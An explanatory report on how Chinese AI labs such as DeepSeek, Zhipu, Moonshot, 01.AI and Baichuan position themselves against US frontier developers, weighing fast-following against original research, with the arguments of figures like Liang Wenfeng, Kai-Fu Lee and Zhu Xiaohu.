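# How Chinese AI labs position themselves against Western frontier developers

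## The Chinese labs and how they came to be called followers

Dozens of companies in China train large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts only three American companies competing for first place: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These are *frontier labs*, the companies that train the most capable models of their day. The Chinese companies have mostly come after them, with less money and fewer advanced chips, and people in both countries have long called the Chinese companies followers. A *fast follower* leaves the inventing to others, waits until they show that something works, then reproduces it quickly and cheaply, which can be good business.

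### How a model is made and shared

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called *parameters* or *weights*, that training adjusts. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The result is a base model, which *post-training* refines for particular tasks, such as writing code, often by rewarding attempts that succeed (reinforcement learning). A company can repeat one stage without the other. When the Beijing company Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it kept the base model of GLM-5.2 and improved it through further post-training, as Xu reported in *China's Z.AI Unveils GLM-5.3, Says It Leads Open-Source AI Models*.

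Both stages use *compute*, the computing power of specialised chips, and so does every answer the finished model gives. Companies usually charge by the *token*, a small unit of text. *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* (Lim, 2024) puts a thousand tokens at about 750 English words. Models with more parameters can generally handle harder problems but cost more to run. Many Chinese models reduce that cost with a design called mixture of experts, which uses only some of the parameters for each request. DeepSeek (2026) lists 1.6 trillion parameters for its V4-Pro model, of which 49 billion, about 3 percent, are active at a time.

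Anyone can download and run the parameters of an *open-weight* model, whereas a closed model is reachable only through its maker's service. Chinese companies tend to call open-weight models "open source". *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026) describes the open-weight GLM-5.2 as a 1.51-terabyte download with 753 billion parameters and a permissive licence. Kimi K3, from the start-up Moonshot AI, is larger, at 2.8 trillion parameters (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*, 2026). Models this large do not fit on a home computer, so a business that wants to run one itself usually rents chips from a cloud provider.

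### The companies

Five start-ups come up most often. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, spun the lab out in 2023, according to a Wall Street Journal article that To Vima carried in August 2026. By then the fund had accumulated 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, which was unusual for a Chinese company outside the big technology groups. DeepSeek sells developers access to its models at low prices and offers its chat assistant for free.

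Zhipu and Moonshot both have ties to Tang Jie, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Tang spun Zhipu out of his laboratory in 2019, and the company now goes by Z.ai abroad and Knowledge Atlas on the stock exchange. *China's Zhipu posts 132% rise in annual revenue on AI boom* (Mo and Chen, 2026) reports that installing models on clients' own servers brought in 533.9 million yuan in 2025, nearly three quarters of Zhipu's 724 million total. Yang Zhilin, a former student of Tang's, founded Moonshot after taking a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. *Moonshot releases and open-sources latest model Kimi K2.6* (CnTechPost, 2026) lists the company's products as a chat app, a programming assistant and paid access for developers, all under the name Kimi. Alibaba and Tencent, which build competing models, are among Moonshot's investors.

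MiniMax was founded by Yan Junjie, a former executive at SenseTime, an older company known for image recognition (Caixin Global, 2026). It has targeted overseas markets from early on, and they brought in more than 70 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut*. The same article describes its chatbot app Talkie, in which users talk to virtual characters. MiniMax also makes models that generate video. StepFun, founded by former Microsoft research executives, supplies models to phone and car makers. Asia Tech Review's *Infrastructure specialist StepFun is China's next AI IPO contender* reports that its products are in more than 40 million smartphones. In January 2026 StepFun appointed a chairman from the car industry and turned further towards AI for cars and robots, according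 to South China Morning Post's *Geely-linked tech veteran Yin Qi joins Chinese AI start-up StepFun as chairman* (2026).

The technology groups can pay for models with money from their other businesses. Alibaba, the online retailer and cloud provider, develops the Qwen models and has won users among start-ups from Southeast Asia to the Middle East by giving many of them away. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps most of its models closed and competes through its products. These include Seedance, which generates video, and the chatbot Doubao, which had 100 million daily users over the Chinese New Year holiday of 2026, according to *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze, and a new word* (Gordon, 2026). Tencent has lagged behind the other two. Its advantage is the messaging service WeChat, which has over a billion monthly users and into which it built an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks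 for its user) in March 2026. Baidu, the search company, was first to market in China with its Ernie chatbot, but Doubao had overtaken it on iPhones by May 2024.

Companies from other industries also began making models. The phone maker Xiaomi released its first MiMo model in 2025, and within twelve months the series accounted for nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among models. In 2023, the food delivery company Meituan took over Lightyear, a model start-up that one of Meituan's co-founders had begun only months before, and it now develops the LongCat models. Gul dates Meituan's entry to June 2026, but Gordon was already listing it among model makers in April.

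### From ChatGPT to the DeepSeek shock

In 2020, Zhipu set out to match OpenAI's GPT-3, an ancestor of ChatGPT. Most of the industry moved later. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet Waves, translated by the newsletter ChinaTalk, Liang recalled that after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, both investors and big companies thought the gap was too wide and chose to concentrate on applications. Many firms built products on the design of Llama, Meta's open-weight model family, which Liang considered reasonable for a company that wanted to get a product out quickly. By May 2024, China had over 200 large language models, according to a state media count that Lim cites.

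Choosing to follow was easier because the internet and smartphone years had persuaded many Chinese that Americans excel at going "from 0 to 1", or creating a technology, and that Chinese companies excel at going "from 1 to 10", or turning it into things people use. Following also carried less risk for a model builder. Waves explained that a new generation of models would appear within months whatever the company did, so it could follow and spend its effort on applications. A firm that tried to change the underlying design had no example to follow and could expect several costly failures.

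DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, did not fit this picture. DeepSeek had redesigned parts of the model so that it needed far less memory, and it charged 1 yuan per million tokens, about a seventieth of the price of GPT-4 Turbo. People called the company the Pinduoduo of AI, after a discount shopping app. Five days later, Zhipu cut the price of an entry-level model. ByteDance then priced its best Doubao model at 0.8 yuan per million tokens, which it said was 99 percent below the industry average. On 21 May Alibaba cut some Qwen prices by up to 97 percent, and within hours Baidu made two of its lighter models free for business users, as Reuters reported in *Chinese tech giants cut prices of language models* (2024).

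Liang told Waves that he had not meant to start a price war. He said DeepSeek's price left a small profit, whereas the big companies had much higher costs and were selling at a loss, as Chinese internet firms had done before when competing for users. The cost comparison is Liang's own, but a change in model design, the kind of work that Chinese firms supposedly left to Americans, had moved prices across the whole Chinese market.

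Chinese labs drew attention abroad in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through problems step by step before answering. It followed R1 with a free assistant. Investors around the world sold technology shares, which Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* attributes to the assistant's low cost. Gul puts the loss in American technology stocks at $1 trillion. Worried investors also called Yang at Moonshot, a Chinese rival, and one asked why he had not seen DeepSeek coming.

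Even so, R1 did not settle whether China had gone from 0 to 1. OpenAI had released a model of the same kind, o1, some months earlier. In an interview that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published in English, the neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo praised R1's efficiency but denied that it was an original, 0-to-1 breakthrough. His examples of such breakthroughs were backpropagation, the basic method for training neural networks, and the Transformer, the design used in nearly all language models. Hardly any model from any country would meet that standard, so his verdict is weaker evidence about Chinese labs in particular than it first appears.

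### The releases of 2026 and the American response

In the spring and summer of 2026, strong Chinese models began to come from several companies rather than one. *China's AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a 'death zone'* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, counted five notable models in eight weeks. Fong, in *China's AI boom triggers global tech realignment*, counted ten from nine companies in 70 days. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst in Beijing, told Bloomberg that China now seemed to have "a repeatable system" for building models close to the best in the world. DeepSeek, MiniMax and ByteDance each released a model on 31 July, two of them for video, according to Liu (2026) in *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements*. Rankings also changed quickly. Kimi K3 stood third in the world on one index in July and ninth by September, according to The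 Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 21 April | Moonshot | Kimi K2.6, open weights | CnTechPost |
| 24 April | DeepSeek | Preview of V4 in two sizes, open weights | DeepSeek |
| 13–16 June | Zhipu | GLM-5.2, first to subscribers, then as open weights | Willison |
| June | Meituan | LongCat-2.0 | Gul |
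| 16 July | Moonshot | Kimi K3, with the weights following on 27 July | Moonshot AI |
| July | Alibaba | Preview of Qwen3.8-Max | The Korea Times |
| 31 July | DeepSeek, MiniMax, ByteDance | V4-Flash, H3 (video), Seedance 2.5 (video) | Liu |
| 14 August | Zhipu | GLM-5.3 | Xu |

On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency responded by accusing Chinese developers of extracting abilities from American models on a large scale. The method is *distillation*, training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger one. Beijing called the accusations unfounded and said that many AI companies use the technique. The accusations made "follower" a harsher term. It had meant a company that learned from American papers and products, and it now also meant one that drew on the American models themselves.

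US export controls already restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, which had partly got round this by renting chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. In November the Commerce Department tightened the rules on those rentals too. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported that Zhipu had postponed releases because it lacked chips. Global Times' *China's full-stack AI ecosystem matures* reported that when Yan Junjie presented MiniMax's new M4 model, he gave it 50 points out of 100 and blamed limited computing power.

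### Catching up and control

The Chinese state has also treated its AI companies as followers, at least in some years. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds a cycle in Communist Party policy since 2017, in which leaders loosen the rules and use technology for growth when they think the country is technologically weak, then reassert control when they feel strong. In the first of four periods, from 2017 to early 2020, the state spent heavily and regulated little, under a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. It then clamped down on technology companies until late 2022. In the third period, prompted by ChatGPT and a weakening economy, officials eased restrictions so that Chinese firms could catch up with American ones.

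The release of DeepSeek's R1 opened the fourth phase of China's AI policy. China's leaders grew more confident and invited AI founders to high-level meetings. Liang, DeepSeek's founder, had already given his views on government policy at an official symposium in January 2025. But the economy stayed weak. Singer and Sheehan point out that confidence is a reason to tighten control and slow growth is a reason to loosen it, so the two forces behind policy conflicted for the first time since 2017.

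Events in 2026 support them fairly well, because Beijing has both helped AI companies and sought to control AI. It backs model developers through a national fund and has made it easier for start-ups to list their shares, partly because Washington can cut foreigners off from the best American models. It has also proposed rules for AI companion apps, a type of product MiniMax sells. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that hostile forces could use AI against China's political system. State help has also shaped the labs. Tang could turn his university laboratory into a company because in 2018 Beijing allowed researchers at state institutions to commercialise their work.

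### Three strategies

Chinese labs now argue for three ways of dealing with the American lead. The first is to follow the proven path, letting the frontier labs pay to find out what works and then reproducing it with fewer chips. The second is to put original research first, using scarce compute on methods that nobody has yet shown to work at scale. Its supporters argue that a company that only follows never gets ahead. The third is to compete on openness and price, giving models away or selling them so cheaply that developers build on them even when an American model is better. A company can combine these approaches. DeepSeek does original research, publishes its weights and undercuts its rivals on price, while Moonshot built its K2 and K3 models partly on techniques that DeepSeek had invented or proved.

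Whether leading or following looks wiser depends on facts that the labs and their critics dispute. A lab loses little by following if the gap to the best American models stays at a few months, but its customers may leave if the gap widens. If Chinese labs learned much of what they know by distilling American models, a successful block on distillation would hurt followers first. Whether the labs could lead at all depends partly on how much they have invented. If compute explains most of the gap, better ideas will close only part of it, and the labs that use chips for experiments are taking the largest risk.

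## The case for following the proven path

A company can follow a frontier lab by training a rival model, or it can stop training large general models and build products on the best open-weight model from another developer. Those who have argued hardest for following have mostly recommended giving up the training, and two well-known start-ups, 01.AI and Baichuan, did so in early 2025.

The most outspoken of them is Zhu Xiaohu (Allen Zhu), managing partner of the venture capital firm GSR Ventures and an early investor in the ride-hailing company Didi. In early 2024 he told Tencent News that investing in start-ups that build language models "makes no sense", because they have neither a use for the model nor data to build a business on, according to CryptoPolitan's *Chinese Investors Are Growing Wary of Investing in AI Startups* (2024). South China Morning Post's *Chinese venture capitalist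 Allen Zhu steers clear of mainland tech firms' AI* reported that he had put no money into such companies in 2023 and thought other funds did so for fear of missing out. Zhu called Moonshot's Yang Zhilin and Baichuan's founder, Wang Xiaochuan, excellent technologists, but said neither had explained clearly to him how his company would make money.

### Why inventing looks like a bad bet

Models go out of date fast. 01.AI, a start-up founded by the former Google China head Kai-Fu Lee, released a model in October 2024 that a Bloomberg interviewer later compared with DeepSeek's. The model kept its commercial edge for about five months. By March 2025 Lee was selling companies a software platform that ran on DeepSeek's models instead, according to 01.AI's transcript, *彭博社对话李开复*.

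Methods also spread, whether or not their inventors publish them. Even Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, who rejects following as a strategy, said in his 2024 interview with Waves, translated by ChinaTalk, that secrecy gives a company only temporary protection and that OpenAI's had not stopped others from catching up. DeepSeek publishes its methods and weights, so a product company can use its models without reproducing the work. Lee also values very large models as "teachers" whose abilities pass to smaller ones through distillation.

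Trying to lead also means paying for failures. When Lee explained 01.AI's retreat in an interview with the Huxiu reporter 宋 (2026), *对话李开复*, he asked how much money the company would have had to raise to come first, and how likely it was to succeed. He regarded base models as a war of resources that only a few firms would survive.

Lee also doubts that the survivors will earn much from the model itself. In March 2025 he compared a base model to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, which is of little use to an office worker without the rest. He argued that kernels had become interchangeable, while Microsoft made a great deal of money from Windows. According to The Decoder, he thought that only a company with hundreds of millions of users could justify pretraining a model, naming Alibaba, Google, DeepSeek and ByteDance. This is because training costs the same however many people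 use the model. For example, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost 50 cents per user at a company with 200 million users, and $100 per user at a company with one million.

The technology groups also make this case, but for other companies. Li Feifei, a vice president of Alibaba Cloud, called large-scale pretraining a money-burning business that only a handful of companies in the world would stay in, according to TMTPost's *AI Enters 'System Battle' Phase, Pretraining to Become an Oligopoly* (2025). Alibaba intends to be one of them and rents computing power to the rest, so it has a commercial interest in this view. Lee also had an interest when he praised DeepSeek, since he was selling a product built on it.

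### "AI Plus" and the view from government

Chinese officials make a version of this argument about the whole economy. Gul contrasts American attempts to build artificial general intelligence with a Chinese concern for practical uses and wide adoption. China's national policy of putting AI to work across industry is called "AI Plus". For officials who want factories, hospitals and local government to become more productive, how many organisations use a model matters more than who invented it.

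The policy also creates customers for companies that follow. Lee told 宋 that 01.AI's projects in the cities of Wuhan and Neijiang were in essence local governments carrying out "AI Plus". 01.AI can do this work without having trained the underlying model. It supplies a platform for building AI agents, installs it on the client's own machines and helps promote it among local state-owned and private firms. The company puts the Neijiang contract at more than 150 million yuan.

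Still, "AI Plus" gives many companies, but not all, a reason to follow. In January 2026 China's state broadcaster aired a programme, transcribed in Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation*, on how Chinese models were becoming a foundation for the world. Zhou Jingren, chief technology officer of Alibaba's cloud business, said Chinese companies were more willing than others to try new models and so led the world in many real uses. But he also said Chinese models had moved from followers into the global first tier, which the programme treated as an achievement. Lee himself called very large models strategically important for China, given foreign restrictions on technology, but he wanted Alibaba to pay for them.

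### What a follower saves

A leading company pays for the training run that produces its finished model and for the experiments needed to work out how to train it, many of which fail. A company that comes later knows which idea worked and can skip most of those experiments.

The best-known estimate of how much compute followers save comes from a private meeting on 26 January 2025, six days after DeepSeek released R1. Li Guangmi, founder of the venture capital firm Shixiang, gathered dozens of researchers and investors to discuss DeepSeek. *DeepSeek* (Schneider, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) translates the meeting's summary, in which participants compare AI progress to a staircase. Explorers train many models to find the next step, and followers then reach it with about a tenth of the compute. The summary does not attribute the figure to anyone, so it is best treated as a rule of thumb among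 practitioners.

Suppose a leader uses 1,000 units of compute to develop a new kind of model, and a follower that skips every experiment needs only 100. If both final runs used the same amount of compute, the leader's experiments took 900 units. They took less than that if better methods had since reduced the compute needed for the follower's run.

This saving depends on the follower knowing the method and using its chips as efficiently as the leader does. In 2024 Liang estimated that the best Chinese work needed about twice the compute because of weaker model design and training, and twice as much again because it learned less from the same data, for a total of four times as much. The table applies his estimate to the example. It assumes that a follower who knows only part of a method needs 100 units of tests to work out the rest, or 400 at the efficiency Liang estimated.

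| The follower's position | Tests | Final run | Total | Share of the leader's 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the method, equally efficient | 0 | 100 | 100 | 10% |
| Knows part of the method, equally efficient | 100 | 100 | 200 | 20% |
| Knows the method, needs four times the compute | 0 | 400 | 400 | 40% |
| Knows part of the method, needs four times the compute | 400 | 400 | 800 | 80% |

In the last row, the advantage almost disappears. Few followers are likely to be in that position now, because Liang's estimate is more than two years old and anyone can adopt the improvements DeepSeek has published since. But the rows show why a company can save a great deal by following a lab that publishes, and much less otherwise.

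Lee said in March 2025 that OpenAI had spent $7 billion on operations in 2024, and he guessed that DeepSeek ran on 2 percent of that, or $140 million. But OpenAI had far more users to serve, so much of the difference is unrelated to which company invented the technology. DeepSeek had also redesigned parts of its models to cut costs, which makes it a poor example of what a company gains by copying.

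### Where the argument weakens

Secrecy does not remove the whole advantage of following, because rivals can learn from the mere existence of a product. OpenAI kept o1, its first reasoning model, closed, but one participant at the January meeting said the companies that came after could still see the finish line, meaning they could measure their progress against a result someone had already reached. Participants also thought reasoning was an easy case because it had required little change to model design. They said it was harder to catch up with a closed model from scratch, whether in language or in models that also handle images and sound.

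A follower also needs people who could have invented some of what it copies. Liang told Waves that technology holds no secrets but that copying takes time and money. He gave the example of Nvidia, whose chips are easy to replicate in theory, though a new team would have to catch up while the technology kept advancing. A follower also needs a fair number of chips. Participants at the meeting doubted that anyone could get meaningful results with only 100, because each test would take too long. Lee has argued that 01.AI's experience of training models still counts, because only a company that can train models can make one answer quickly and cheaply. But many of the people who could train them left when he stopped training large ones.

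The claim that profit lies in applications has a weakness, which Zhu has stated most bluntly. At the Zhongguancun Forum in 2025, he repeated that start-ups waste resources by training base models and should use DeepSeek's. TMTPost's *Chinese Venture Capitalist Calls AI Applications "Shell Wrappers"* (2025) reported that he then said AI applications have no natural protection against competitors either. He said a company has to build its defences outside AI, for example by working its software deep into a client's routines or by owning special data or hardware. On his account, an application company's only advantage over a model builder is lower costs.

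Companies that make models can also take business from those that build applications. In a 2024 panel that ChinaTalk translated, the computer scientist Li Hang expected Chinese companies to keep finding opportunities in applications, as they had before. Zhang Hongjiang, another computer scientist, thought this time might be different because the aim was now a general technology, and each new version or feature from OpenAI put some companies out of business. Li answered that a large general model cannot always replace a small one in a particular field. Much depends on how specialised the field is, which gives a follower a reason to choose a narrow one.

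When Waves asked Liang about Zhu's view, he called it logically consistent but better suited to companies that want to make money fast. He said America's most profitable companies were all technology companies that had built deep foundations before their breakthroughs. That is true of the winners, but it is little evidence of a start-up's chances of becoming one, which was Zhu's concern. Liang was also freer to disagree than founders who needed outside investors and had to answer Zhu's question about revenue. His hedge fund paid for DeepSeek, and he told Waves that money had never been the problem.

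### What happened to the firms that stopped

In the same interview, Liang guessed that two or three of the six other leading model start-ups would survive and that the rest might change into something else. Four of the six still train general models in 2026: Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot and StepFun. Baichuan and 01.AI have moved away from general models.

01.AI moved first, shortly before R1 came out. Alibaba, one of its main investors, took on most of the 01.AI staff who trained very large models and ran computing systems. In KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI's pivot*, Lee denied having sold the teams and said his company would keep developing smaller, faster models. He said he expected larger models to be better but doubted that a start-up could pay for them. By March 2025, 01.AI had turned to DeepSeek's models.

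The change was painful before orders grew. At the worst point, a third of the desks stood empty, according to 虎嗅's *零一万物三周年内部讲话* (2026), Huxiu's account of a speech Lee gave to his staff. Revenue was a little over 100 million yuan in 2024. In 2025, audited revenue reached 250 million yuan, on orders of about 500 million. By May 2026 the order book had passed 1.5 billion yuan, and Lee hoped to break even that year and apply for a stock market listing in 2027. 聯合新聞網's *李開復旗下零一萬物啟動上市前融資 力拚2027年赴港IPO* reported that about half the business now comes from outside mainland China.

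A sceptical commentary, 虎嗅's *李开复为零一万物讲新故事* (2026), argues that clients are buying Lee's reputation. He met over a hundred chief executives in a year and is the company's best salesman. The work is largely custom, which risks slow payment and is hard to repeat for the next client. In January 2025 Lee wanted standard products and no one-off projects, because those often lose money. But by June 2026 he told 宋 that AI had made custom work quick, and that customisation might be a condition for growing large.

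Baichuan's original slogan, which would suit any lab that follows the proven path, was to be one step behind OpenAI on ideals and three steps ahead on putting AI to use. In March 2025, reports emerged that it had stopped training new general models and would concentrate on medicine, according to DoNews' *百川智能*. Almost all of founder Wang Xiaochuan's co-founders opposed the move, and by July 2026 all of them had left, according to 达摩财经's *百川智能联创全员出走，王小川孤军奋战* (2026). The company has since released several medical models and a family doctor app. It still had about 3 billion yuan in the bank early in 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *兩岸人物／百川王小川 進擊AI醫療* (2026), but it has yet to show that patients, hospitals or drug companies will pay. It also still competes with much larger companies. Alibaba, JD.com and Meituan all run online health businesses, and Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, has heavily advertised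 its own health assistant.

Lee's forecast for the companies that kept training has turned out too pessimistic. In March 2025 he expected the Chinese model makers DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance to last, with perhaps one or two others, and said nobody wanted to fund base models any more. Less than a year later, Zhipu and MiniMax had listed their shares. Wang objected that the listed companies' market values did not match their ability to make money, according to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】百川智能發布新一代開源醫療模型，預計明年啟動IPO* (2026). Wang may be right, but investors were still funding base models.

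01.AI and Zhipu are the closest comparison because they sell much the same service, mostly installing models on clients' own servers. Zhipu's 2025 revenue was nearly three times 01.AI's, though Zhipu also had large models to train and 01.AI did not. 01.AI now adapts Zhipu's GLM, among other models, for its customers.

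## The case for original research first

Liang Wenfeng accepts much of the case for following. He agrees that copying a model costs far less than inventing one, that no company can keep its methods secret for long, and that model makers will not earn enormous profits. Even so, he runs DeepSeek as a research company. Its goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it described at its founding in 2023 as human-level AI. Liang regards its products as by-products of that research.

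### Two interviews and a leak

Liang has explained this position at length three times. He gave Waves two interviews, the first in May 2023 (Yu, 2023, *The Madness of High-Flyer*) and the second in July 2024. On 20 May 2026 he talked for nearly four hours to the investors in DeepSeek's first round of outside funding.

That meeting was private. A transcript began circulating online in July, and neither DeepSeek nor Liang had confirmed it when Zhang (2026) reported on it in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Beliūnas (2026) writes in *DeepSeek's leaked investor call* that speech-recognition software had garbled the names of some rival models. Some statements also contradict each other. Wu points out in *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* that Liang says resources are not a problem and later calls them the biggest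 bottleneck. In a single answer, he says China lags the United States by anywhere from six months to two years.

The gist of the transcript is probably genuine. Two days after the meeting, and two months before the leak, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that Liang had told investors he would put open-source AGI research ahead of commercialisation. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported that DeepSeek suspended its second funding round after the leak, partly because online reports of Liang's remarks had frustrated him. Beliūnas adds that Liang's rule for setting prices fits the profit margin DeepSeek published in 2025, although a forger could have used that figure too. The transcript is good evidence of how Liang's argument has developed, but its individual figures and phrases are less reliable.

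### Why following is not enough

In 2023, Liang told Yu that a company wanting only to copy could use published papers and code to train a model in a few attempts, or simply adjust an existing one. He said research takes more compute and better staff. He planned both to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-4 and to investigate what was still mysterious about it.

By July 2024 Liang had a fuller reason for paying the extra cost. He thought the gap that mattered was between originality and imitation, not the one or two years by which people often said Chinese AI was behind. Unless that changed, he told Waves, China would always be a follower.

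Liang compared AI progress to Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips. He said Chinese firms had grown used to waiting 18 months for better hardware and software. They now expected AI to improve in the same way as companies trained larger models, forgetting that generations of researchers, mostly in the West, had worked to make such progress happen. He thought Nvidia owed its lead to a community of researchers and companies that could see the next generation of technology coming, and that many Chinese chip projects struggled because they had only second-hand information.

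This argument works better for a country than for a company. If every Chinese lab follows others' research, none of them learns to choose a direction before anyone knows whether it will work. But a single company can leave original research to others and still make money, so Liang's premise does not contradict Zhu Xiaohu's advice to start-ups. Liang also has to explain how originality benefits the company that pays for it.

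### A team as the lasting advantage

By Liang's own account, the benefit of original research cannot be secrecy. In 2023 he expected both big companies and start-ups to have their own language models within a year, because the underlying work was public, and he doubted that anyone could quickly build an overwhelming technical lead. If methods spread that fast, copying looks like a better business than original research.

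In 2024, Liang replied that a copier gets the method but not the people who found it. He argued that DeepSeek's staff gain know-how by working on hard problems and together form an organisation that can keep inventing. He called this the company's moat, an advantage that competitors cannot easily remove.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told Waves that the memory-saving design in DeepSeek-V2, called multi-head latent attention, began with a young researcher's idea. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each piece of text to what came before. The researcher had studied how attention designs were evolving and thought of an alternative. DeepSeek then formed a team, which spent months getting it to work. The new design used 5 to 13 percent of the memory that the common one needed. An AI researcher told Waves that most companies would have rejected such an idea at the outset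 because they lacked confidence.

Liang organises DeepSeek to give such ideas a chance. In 2024, any employee could use the training cluster without approval, and managers assigned resources only when an idea showed promise. By 2026, joint tasks set by the company were supposed to take no more than half of anyone's working time, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. Employees could spend the rest on research they chose themselves, as long as there was enough compute.

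V2 is evidence that this way of working can produce an important invention, but a company can lose its advantage if the people leave. At the 2026 meeting, Liang called keeping the team together DeepSeek's only core interest and its biggest risk. He said the company would definitely build AGI if nobody left, which goes far beyond his evidence. Wu objects that a stable team can still choose the wrong direction or run short of chips.

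### Restraint

In 2026 Liang used the word restraint for an idea he had only touched on in the interviews, that of giving up gains now to improve the odds of a larger one later. Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, remarks that technology founders are not known for restraint. Liang reasoned that AI would become so valuable that even a small share would make a company very rich, so DeepSeek should worry first about whether it succeeds and only later about the size of its share.

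His main example is video generation. He considers it a good business, but DeepSeek will not enter it because he sees no connection between it and making models more intelligent. He also rules out 3D generation and, for now, world models, AI systems that simulate how an environment will change.

The same principle explains what DeepSeek did when its chat assistant suddenly became popular in early 2025. It kept the service running but did not try to make money from the new users or build a "super-app" that combines many services, like WeChat. Liang told the investors that he did not want to become the next ByteDance or Tencent.

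Liang said refusing work lets DeepSeek concentrate its people and chips on a few problems and gives researchers time to explore. According to ChinaTalk's analysis of the transcript, the company deliberately left many of its products unimproved. Liang thinks research towards AGI produces models that DeepSeek can sell with little extra effort anyway. He said DeepSeek had even considered dropping its consumer products, but their users would not leave.

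Liang also argued that a company should be harder to beat if it demands less. A company that wants 5 percent of the world's economic output would lose to one that offers the same service for 1 percent, which would lose to one that accepts 0.1 percent. This would stop only when the share is too small for a company to survive on.

Liang's main evidence for restraint is DeepSeek's own record. He told the investors that nothing else could explain how a group of ordinary people with little money, few chips and no reputation had done so well. But DeepSeek started with many chips by Chinese standards. In 2023, Yu reported that High-Flyer had invested 1 billion yuan in the supercomputer that held its A100 chips, and that no more than five companies in China had a stock of that size. Restraint may have helped DeepSeek use its chips well, but a start-up without those resources could not expect the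 same results from restraint alone.

A company also has to choose well what not to work on. In 2024, Liang named three bets on the way to AGI: mathematics and code, natural language, and multimodality (handling images or sound as well as text). He thought contact with the real world might also be necessary. By 2026 he was calling multimodality a component that DeepSeek would build, but not part of its main line of research. If video or world models matter sooner than he expects, companies such as ByteDance and MiniMax will have more experience with them.

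### From confidence to compute

Liang's explanation of why Chinese labs trail American ones has changed. In 2024 he mostly blamed habit, saying that for 30 years Chinese companies had cared about making money and neglected innovation. He said they lacked confidence and did not know how to organise talented people to invent things, but were not short of capital, since ByteDance and Tencent earned large profits by world standards.

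He expected this to change once society let people who did difficult research become rich and famous, and he has since become an example himself. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026) described him as the world's richest creator of AI models.

According to Zhang, at the 2026 meeting he attributed every difference in talent, models and applications to computing power. He thought Chinese researchers were as able as American ones but developed more slowly because they could run fewer experiments. He said DeepSeek had achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of the computing power, but it could not afford to train a model as large as the biggest American ones, even if it spent all its new funding on chips.

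The change is smaller than it looks, because Liang had already told Waves in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the bans on advanced chips. DeepSeek's success with V2 and R1 may also have given Chinese labs some of the confidence he thought they lacked. He was now speaking to investors whose money would buy chips, so he had a reason to stress the shortage.

Liang argued that scarce compute doesn't make it reckless to pursue research that may fail, because the early stage uses very little of it. He told the investors that exploration mainly needs many people thinking about a problem. In the translation by The Low Down (2026), a newsletter on Asia's digital economy, he compared it to a lucky dip, which anyone can try without knowing who will pull out a prize. A team needs chips later, when it tests an idea properly and builds a model with it.

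This can be true only of the first idea. Liang himself said in 2023 that research takes more compute than copying because it requires many experiments, and in 2026 that a shortage of experiments had held his researchers back. The new attention design also shows how much work it can take to turn an idea into a usable method.

The argument is most convincing for problems that nobody has solved. Liang's next goal is continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from experience after training ends. He said that nobody had found a method that really works, so a lab cannot save compute by reproducing a known result. But a lab with more chips can still test more ideas, so DeepSeek may end up following other labs anyway.

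Liang also cited scarce compute as a new argument against so many companies following at once. He complained that too many Chinese developers were training base models and repeating one another's work, while the United States concentrated its resources in about three companies. He expected three or four Chinese competitors to remain.

Liang's attitude to outside money has changed more than his view of research. By 2023 he had talked to possible funders and found that venture capitalists wanted quick products and a way to sell their stakes. In 2024 he told Waves that DeepSeek had no short-term plans to raise money. In May 2026 DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan, including 20 billion from Liang himself, according to Zhang. It had completed another round by November.

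### Who pays for the research

The most obvious objection is that a research company without products needs a rich patron, and few start-ups have a backer like High-Flyer. Liang hardly disputed this in 2023, when he told Yu that he probably could not find a commercial reason for DeepSeek's work because basic research earns a very low return. He compared the work to a family buying a piano, which makes sense if the family can afford it and has people eager to play.

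By 2026, he also had a commercial answer. He told investors that DeepSeek might earn a few hundred million dollars from business customers that year. If technical progress stopped, the company could focus on selling access to its existing models, which he thought could support a listed company.

One investor asked whether DeepSeek resembled Bell Labs, the AT&T research laboratory known for the transistor. Liang answered that Bell Labs did not have to sell anything, whereas DeepSeek had to survive as a company because the government would not give it a cent. But the state has put money into DeepSeek as an investor, through the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which joined the May round.

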